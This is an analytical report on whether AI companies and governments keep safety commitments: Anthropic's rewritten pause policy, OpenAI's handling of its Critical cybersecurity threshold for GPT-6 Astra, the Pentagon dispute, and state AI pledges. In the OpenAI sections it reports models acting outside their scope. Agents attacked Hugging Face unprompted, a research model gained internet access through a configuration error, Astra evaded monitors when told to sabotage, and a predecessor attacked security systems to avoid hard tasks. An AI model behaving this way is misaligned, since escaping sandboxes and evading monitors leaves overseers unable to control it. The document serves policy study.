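Anthropic's revenue kept rising after February. That rules out a mass departure of customers, but it could easily hide a smaller loss. If revenue would otherwise have doubled in the following year, and the reversal reduced that doubled total by a twentieth, it would still have grown by 90 percent. New products were also attracting customers. In the same week as the rewrite, the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which may have won it some customers and lost it others.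 Nobody can separate these effects using total revenue.

Customers also had little immediate reason to leave. The safeguards on the products they were using stayed in place, and they lost only protection against some future model. Many of them had probably never read the policy.

Employees had more at stake, and the survey experiments suggest that people who depend on a promisor's next promise are more likely to punish a broken one. There is no public count of people who resigned or turned down job offers over the change. Amodei's recollection about recruits covers the company's whole history, so it can't show whether anything changed after February. Only the company could test this fairly, by comparing how often candidates accepted offers before and after February and asking those who declined for their reasons.

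Investors could not react through a public share price in February, because Anthropic was still a private company. When it went public that November, after the reversal, many people were willing to buy the shares. They may have disregarded the change or welcomed it.

Officials in Washington were even less likely to object. The administration opposed slowing AI down, and the Pentagon wanted the company to impose fewer restrictions. Some state and European rules require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic addresses those requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so rewriting the voluntary policy did not necessarily change what it had told regulators.

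The reversal also affected the credibility of the company's future promises. Williams and Freund accept that people may now have less confidence in its new commitments, and think its record under the new policy will decide whether it regains their trust. Any loss of confidence would be almost invisible until the company wanted a rival or a government to rely on its word and they asked for proof.

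### Restraint without a duty

On 31 August 2026, six months after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced that it had paused some training for several weeks. The pause covered its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about the dangers of later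 ones. But he thought an extra year or two had become far more valuable, because researchers could now learn so much from current models.

If he is right, the case for pausing grows stronger as models improve, whereas in the usual commitment problem the promisor's reasons to keep its word weaken over time. But a developer can also have more to lose by pausing as models improve, so it may become less willing to pause even as it values a pause more.

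The essay commits Anthropic to very little. Amodei proposed three steps but committed the company only to the first, admitting embedded evaluators. The other two depended on other companies and governments. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his second essay, in November, he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That is an if-then commitment, but its trigger is what the company's leaders believe, which no outsider can test.

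On 30 November, the company announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company also announced that it was holding back releases, and it adopted a 14-day waiting period. Amodei described these actions as first steps towards following his proposed legislation voluntarily, which he hoped to formalise over time.

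Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. The decision is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss when no rule requires it. It also weakens the simplest interpretation of February's rewrite, that the company had lost interest in restraint.

However, the episode does not show that the old promise was unnecessary. The company chose when to stop, for how long, and what to call the result. It also acted in unusually favourable conditions. The summer's incidents had made caution easier to defend, and OpenAI had paused some training too, so Anthropic was less likely to end up pausing alone. A binding promise is most useful in worse conditions, such as when a rival is about to overtake the company and no recent accident has frightened anyone.

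Outsiders can't measure the delay, as Tech Trenches pointed out, but the waiting period should be easier to verify. Its length is fixed, so an embedded evaluator would only need to know when it began and ended.

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because index funds had to buy shares that day. Even investors who were reacting to the news may have liked something other than caution. They may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model is impressive enough to worry its makers, or that competitors will also slow down and all the companies will spend less.

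A better test would cover several delays on days without forced buying, and subtract the movement in similar companies' shares. It would also have to include a broken promise, because investors who are pleased by a voluntary delay might be just as pleased when the company cancels the next delay.

### Why the escape clause went unused

The escape-clause model predicts that a promisor under exceptional pressure will suspend its promise, accept the agreed penalty, and resume the promise later. Anthropic's policy had an escape clause, and the 2024 version was broad enough to be useful, but the company rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause.

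The earlier invented example helps to explain this choice. The promisor lost 3 by keeping its promise in an ordinary year and 12 in a bad year, and could suspend it for a penalty of 6. Over ten years with one bad year, it would lose 9 × 3 + 6 = 33. If it could also delete the promise permanently, it would avoid all of those losses, so deletion would be worthwhile for any one-off penalty below 33. Audiences that impose a penalty of 8 for breaking the promise may believe they have bound the promisor, but they would have to impose a penalty about four times as large for deleting it. This calculation omits the goodwill that a promise earns each year, which would make keeping it more attractive.

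Deleting a commitment probably brings a smaller penalty than breaching it. A company that trains a dangerous model in defiance of its own policy gives reporters an obvious story. A company that changes its policy beforehand can publish its reasons the same day, and nobody can point to a dangerous model that it should have stopped. Companies therefore have a reason to change their policies early. Anthropic said it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels", and Karnofsky considered the change urgent.

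Version 3.0 keeps something like the admissions that METR's draft escape clause required. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models do too, and to show unredacted reports to its ordinary staff. But an admission in a routine report probably hurts a company less than one it makes only when it breaks its word. Williams and Freund likewise doubt that a report justifying a dangerous release would cause as much alarm as a pause.

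The new reports resemble CSET's instalment costs. They can show that the company's interest in safety is fading, but they can't make it wait.

In both 2023 and 2026, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, which had no veto. The company only had to publish a new version by the day it took effect, and version 3.0 took effect on the day it was announced. If the policy had required a year's notice before removing a duty to pause, the old promise would have stayed in force until February 2027, with its escape clause available in an emergency. If the notice period applied only to that duty, the company could still have replaced a faulty test within a week.

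## Case reports: OpenAI's critical threshold and Anthropic's military red lines

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to act on it. OpenAI had to act on its own promise in August 2026, when it suspected that it had built a model at its highest danger level. Six months earlier, the American military had demanded that Anthropic abandon a different kind of promise, two limits on how the military could use its models.

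### What OpenAI promised at "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

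In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

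Taken literally, the framework lets the halt end once OpenAI has decided what safeguards it needs, although a separate rule requires adequate safeguards for as long as development continues. The framework gives pages of examples for High but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

The original 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* looked stricter than the 2025 version. The company could keep developing a model only if it scored "high" or below after safeguards, and could release it only if it scored "medium" or below. The newer version removed the medium level and allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The change may matter less than it seems, because a dangerous model that refused nearly every harmful request might have scored "medium" under the old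 system.

The 2025 framework also has an escape clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

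The public acknowledgement resembles the agreed penalty in the escape-clause model, but OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold. The minimum level of safeguards also falls if the rival's standards fall. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival, though it would have to argue that the overall risk had barely changed.

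When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce.

The people who make these judgements all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The company's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, and the group makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

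### The threshold arrives

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The company then paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in another model, GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the July incident.

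| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What it continued or started |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, and many Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| 3 September | Astra's most advanced hacking functions, except for a small group of testers | Release of Astra |
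| 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests, then training again from 1 October |

The August pauses were partial, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out at the time. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the activity being monitored. The monitoring is an instalment cost, in CSET's terms, and it would be better evidence of the company's continuing interest in safety if outsiders could see how much OpenAI spends on it.

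On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. It also said the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, which began two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests in which Astra broke through the defences of a widely used browser and an operating system without expert guidance. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on Irregular's results.

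OpenAI deserves credit for not doing so, but the label did not threaten its business. Announcing that a model is better at hacking than any other the company has built is also a kind of advertising. OpenAI had suspected the problem for 25 days and had already restarted its large training run. Karnofsky's point about incentives applies, since crossing the threshold meant weeks of delay instead of an indefinite stop.

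The next interruption came on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. It said it had resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and had then closed the several ways out they found.

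Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

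In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company had planned to release it in October. None of the framework's numbered levels covers that behaviour by itself, so the decision looks more like a judgement about one product than the automatic result of a threshold. Customers had not yet used the model, and the public learned of the decision from the newspaper's report.

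### Did the release keep the promise?

OpenAI has a good case that it followed its framework. It tightened its controls when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Then, as the framework also sets out, the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, the leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI restricted the functions that worried it most.

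The safeguards had also improved. When OpenAI tested whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test measured how often models given a very hard task would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

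The argument that OpenAI broke its promise depends on the word "halt". If Astra was already Critical on 7 August and OpenAI had no Critical standard, its framework required a complete stop until the company had written one. OpenAI never halted Astra's development, and on 7 August it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. Eleven days later it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for its research, but was still planning the framework update it had expected to finish before reaching this point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

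OpenAI can answer, correctly, that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. But because the company announced the finding and the remedy together, the duty to halt may not have applied for even a day. A developer that chooses when to make the finding can always arrange this. The framework partly addresses this problem by requiring extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it uses the word "halt" only for the threshold itself.

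The framework also doesn't put a number on "sufficiently minimize". At a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI relies on other defences to catch such people, including classifiers and bans, but its published figures don't show how often all these defences fail together.

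Astra had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a large increase in abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, but it had limited time and did not test whether Astra could actually do so. The framework's suggested response to such an ability is to require a safety argument that holds up despite it. OpenAI made its full argument in an internal report and published a summary. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

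It is fairest to say that OpenAI reinterpreted the development rule, turning an instruction to halt development into an instruction to halt only work that did not meet its new controls. The original wording is loose enough to permit this, and the new rule may be more sensible, since some of the work that continued was meant to make the model safer. The release met the framework's test, but that test is whether OpenAI's leadership considers the safeguards sufficient, so almost any release the leadership approved would pass.

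OpenAI had already faced a dispute over the wording of its framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported an allegation that the company broke its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex that February, which OpenAI denied. For a model at High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, but it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone for long periods. A reader can take that phrase as background or as a condition for requiring the safeguards, and a company under pressure will probably choose the second reading.

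The September incident is more relevant to OpenAI's safeguards during development than to its decision to release Astra. If the research model was also at Critical, the framework required OpenAI to protect it adequately during training, and the protection failed. OpenAI stopped under its own procedures and fixed the problem, so the promise had some effect. But the incident came less than four weeks after the company had restarted its largest run on the basis of new security requirements.

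### The limits the Pentagon wanted removed

In July 2025, the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said that it did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic had excluded, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. This argument has some merit, because elected governments, unlike AI companies, answer to voters for military policy, and an officer in an emergency cannot wait for a vendor's permission.

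Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI system could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore permit much of what he wanted to prevent.

He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence but objected that current models were not reliable enough to control them. The surveillance limit is thus a true red line, whereas the weapons limit is closer to a safety threshold because better models could satisfy it.

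Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic published the policy without its old promise to pause. He gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, it could lose the contract and be labelled a supply-chain risk, or the government might compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law on directing private industry. Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the government would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating its models as essential to it.

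On the Friday, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal notice that followed in March was narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Anthropic's models in work on defence contracts.

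The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company had said that month that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the full $200 million, even if it all came in one year, would have been about 1.4 percent of the total. The designation was far more dangerous, because many large businesses sell something to the military and might drop Anthropic as a precaution. In court filings, the company said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns and that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It was asking for urgent relief at the time, so it had a strong incentive to estimate high.

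Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. Anthropic separately challenged a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different statute, before an appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The two provisional rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to keep working with other agencies.

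### How customers, staff and rivals responded

Consumers rewarded the refusal quickly. The day after the deadline, Anthropic's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, and Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that Americans deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often that Saturday as the day before. But deleting a free app takes a few seconds, and many people reinstall one later. Business customers, who had more money at stake, were asking whether they could still safely buy from Anthropic.

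Employees also took Anthropic's side. Hundreds at its competitors Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the two limits, and some later backed Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement. This supports the idea that staff enforce promises more readily than customers do. But many of these employees already believed in the policy they were defending, so it doesn't show how they would have responded if a company had broken a promise they disliked.

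OpenAI matched Anthropic's restraint but also took advantage of it by making its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement contained the same two prohibitions, although it let the military use the models for lawful purposes. After criticism, he admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's red lines could keep its own models out of certain uses, but could not stop the Pentagon from turning to OpenAI as a replacement supplier.

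### Comparing the two promises

| | OpenAI's Critical threshold | Anthropic's military limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Fairly clear trigger, but "halt" and "sufficiently minimize" are open to interpretation | Short and easy to repeat, though the weapons limit depends on how reliable models become |
| Visibility of a breach | Outsiders can see the release but not whether the safeguards are adequate | Anyone would have noticed the company giving in, but few could detect misuse on a classified network |
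| Who paid | OpenAI, by an amount it largely chose | Anthropic, by an amount the government chose |
| Audience that mattered most | The company's own leadership | The government, as customer and as regulator |

The Pentagon's public ultimatum made Anthropic's promise harder to break. In 2025, the company could have dropped the limits by renegotiating a contract that few people had read. By the end of February 2026, newspapers around the world had reported both limits and the deadline to the minute, and any concession would have looked like surrender. Fearon described this kind of lock-in in military crises, but here the adversary, the Pentagon, created the audience.

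OpenAI's threshold had no such opponent. Nobody with access to the evidence had a reason to argue publicly that the company should have halted everything on 7 August, and customers mostly wanted the new model. Its leaders may have held back because they were frightened by what their agents had done in July, expected regulators to investigate, or took the framework seriously. Any of these motives would have led to much the same announcements, so the episode is weak evidence that the written promise bound them.

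The same doubt applies to Anthropic, whose leaders evidently wanted the two limits anyway. Its behaviour that week is still informative, because it abandoned one promise and defended another at considerable risk. The pause promise could have stopped the company's main business for an unknown period while rivals moved ahead, whereas the military limits excluded two uses and let it keep training bigger models. A company's willingness to take risks for one kind of safety promise therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will keep another.

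The dispute also reverses the usual account of audience costs, because a powerful audience punished a company for keeping its promise. The threats raised G, the gain from breaking the promise in the earlier sum, from a contract worth at most $200 million to possibly billions. Few companies could count on surviving such threats, and a smaller one with the same convictions might have given in.

Only a court could reduce the penalty. Lin's order helped Anthropic refuse without being ruined, but it did not require the company to keep refusing, nor did it stop the Pentagon from building the systems Anthropic had declined to supply.

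## Case reports: what governments promised on AI and what became of it

In the Pentagon dispute, a government punished a company for keeping a promise. Governments have also made their own promises about dangerous AI at summits, in executive orders and in election manifestos, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Within about two years, those governments or their successors had dropped or shelved the most important ones, and voters had little influence on these decisions.

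### The Seoul thresholds

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also agreed to identify the risks they shared, but they set no limits on the models.

Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Their examples included a model that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They planned to finish proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

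The signatories had promised only to work on thresholds, so a government could keep its word by attending meetings. The main audience for the promise was the other signatories, who could ask about progress at the Paris summit. But the host of a summit largely decides what leaders discuss, and France wanted to discuss investment. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), the summit focused heavily on economic opportunity. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The summit set no thresholds, and as of December 2026 states appear not to have agreed on a list of them.

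The new administration in Washington, which took office three weeks before the summit, can't be the whole explanation, because France had already changed its position. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose AI models, about 18 months after proposing such rules itself. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying with the rules could kill the company. Competition therefore seems to have changed French policy before any election did.

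The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also stopped giving attention to its AI code of conduct without withdrawing it. The code, published in 2023, advised developers to test their models for biological threats. Kraus found that the G7's 2025 *Statement on AI for Prosperity* did not contain the word "safety". The missing word is weak evidence on its own, since leaders may leave out a subject that an earlier document covers. But the statement also left out AI-assisted biological threats and fraud, and the main risks it discussed were strain on power grids and missing out on the technology.

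Each G7 leader could have objected, but most were trying to avoid a quarrel with President Trump over tariffs and defence. Allies put little pressure on a government to keep a promise when the strongest ally wants it dropped.

### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the closest the United States had come to a national safety threshold. Developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) had to report it to the government and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to stop training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this computing threshold with those in other laws and proposals.

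The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo anything that conflicted with the new policy.

A new government reversed the AI reporting rules, and could say that it was keeping its own promise by doing so. Few of the people who voted for it had those rules in mind, so the election result is weak evidence of whether they wanted the reports to stop. An audience cost is the political penalty leaders face for breaking promises they made themselves. A successor who campaigned against the promise does not face that penalty for breaking it, and might face one for keeping it.

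In June 2026, apparently because of the hacking abilities of new models, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's legal summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The government then kept the scheme's rules private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so voters and legislators who haven't read them can't punish a departure from them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the White House to publish the rules, partly so that Congress could use them in drafting legislation.

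### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, it softened the promise in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". By August 2025, as Kraus points out, the government was still delaying a bill but had published a plan for exploiting AI's opportunities. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging one.

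Competition is a more likely reason for the delay than a change of British government or hostile voters. The party that made this promise was still in office, and most of the British public said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI. But Britain wanted AI companies to invest, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harmed American firms. This reason is inferred from the circumstances, and a crowded parliamentary timetable may explain some of the delay.

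Voters and members of Parliament were the natural audience for this promise, but the manifesto gave no date for the bill. The government can therefore say it still intends to legislate, and it did not break its word on any particular day. The promise has faded like the climate targets that companies stopped mentioning. A commitment to introduce a bill by the end of 2025 would have given the opposition and the press something to report when the deadline passed.

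### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI). Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Huang has since resigned from Nvidia, so a successor who did not sign will have to carry out his part.

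The one-page accord has four parts. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are breaking into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess it, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on the tests.

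None of the four parts sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. If an auditor found that a model was extremely dangerous but that the company's monitoring of it worked perfectly, the company would still have complied.

*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders has no legal force and that Trump called it morally binding. Nearly all its duties fall on the companies, which make their promises to the government. A government can enforce such promises by threatening to regulate any company that breaks them. But the accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that turning the four steps into law "may make sense" at some later point. The threat is even weaker because Trump has repeatedly said that regulation would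 hold the industry back.

In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 3 December, its members met the companies and agreed on the deadlines below, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The last column is inferred from the nature of each step and is not part of the agreement.

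| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | Whether an auditor exists, if the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
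| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a board committee review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

These dates improve on the original text, because a company that has no auditor on 1 January will clearly be late. They show less about the auditor's quality. A company could meet all four deadlines with a friendly auditor and low standards, much as some developers kept their Seoul pledge by publishing a thin safety framework.

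Congress will also become a more demanding audience for the accord when Democrats take control in January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that calls for new restrictions on AI development are building. The president can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the new majority may struggle to pass a strict law. But it can hold hearings without his consent and ask executives under oath what their auditors found. Schultz's argument about opposition parties applies here, since Democrats have a reason to publicise a breach that the White House would rather ignore. They also have a reason to exaggerate one, so an auditor's published report would be more informative than a hearing.

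### Red lines and "joint guardrails"

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce the agreement. By early December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement, and there was little sign that one was close.

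No government broke its word by missing this deadline, because petitioners had set it. They could embarrass governments but not accuse them of inconsistency. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

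In late September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue, according to a link in *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. His position may be consistent, since a president can reject rules made by many countries and still accept a bargain with one. But he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, so the promise is too vague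 for either leader to break.

Bessent described something closer to a red line. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. The American version doesn't define "major" or "involved". An officer who approves a hundred computer-selected targets in five minutes is involved in the decision, but he has only three seconds for each, and nobody outside the armed forces could tell whether he had looked at them.

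Biden and Xi set a precedent for joint guardrails on AI when they agreed to limit its role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials held talks on AI in Geneva. Kraus says that several of Biden's international efforts on AI seem to have fizzled or lost priority under Trump. A future president could let joint guardrails lapse in the same way.

The main audience for the American promise is Beijing, which can respond to a breach by abandoning its own restraint. Beijing's suspicion will be hard to overcome. When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called this an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to a passage quoted in Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. Trump rejected the same proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". Both governments treated a call for restraint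 as a question of which country would gain an advantage.

The small movement since then probably came more from events than from any earlier commitment. KJZZ notes that Trump announced the guardrails while he was under pressure over technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters had also just shown their dislike of data centres. If outages and elections can move a president towards restraint, he could abandon it when those pressures ease.

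### How a powerful state could reassure a rival

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a more extreme version of this problem. Patell and Guest suppose that the United States might build AI powerful enough to let it dominate every other country, and that a rival who expected this might attack first. To prevent this, the United States would have to convince the rival that it would not use AI to threaten the rival's survival.

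A promise of this kind has two special weaknesses. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and people who gain enormous power may discover new uses for it. The rival therefore has to trust future officials in circumstances nobody has experienced.

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling model to this case. In their version, the promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it at least equals what an aggressive United States would gain by dominating its rival.

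Spending money in advance does not help, because it leaves that gain unchanged. An aggressive government would also gladly pay for the gesture, because a government that plans to dominate later has even more reason to avoid an early war.

Voters are unlikely to impose a penalty that large. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. The survey evidence is a little more encouraging. The two cite a 2025 experiment by Takei which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, and Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who went to war after promising not to. But a 12-point drop in approval is small compared with world dominance, and an appeal to the national interest would probably make the drop smaller.

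Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make the promise harder to break. The more ordinary ones include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. The second would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict partly as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, but a first strike by AI-designed weapons might last an hour and involve no soldiers.

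They also describe three mechanisms that they call speculative.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. The host seizes or destroys them if it breaks its promise. | It may be able to take the chips back by force, or may no longer need them. |
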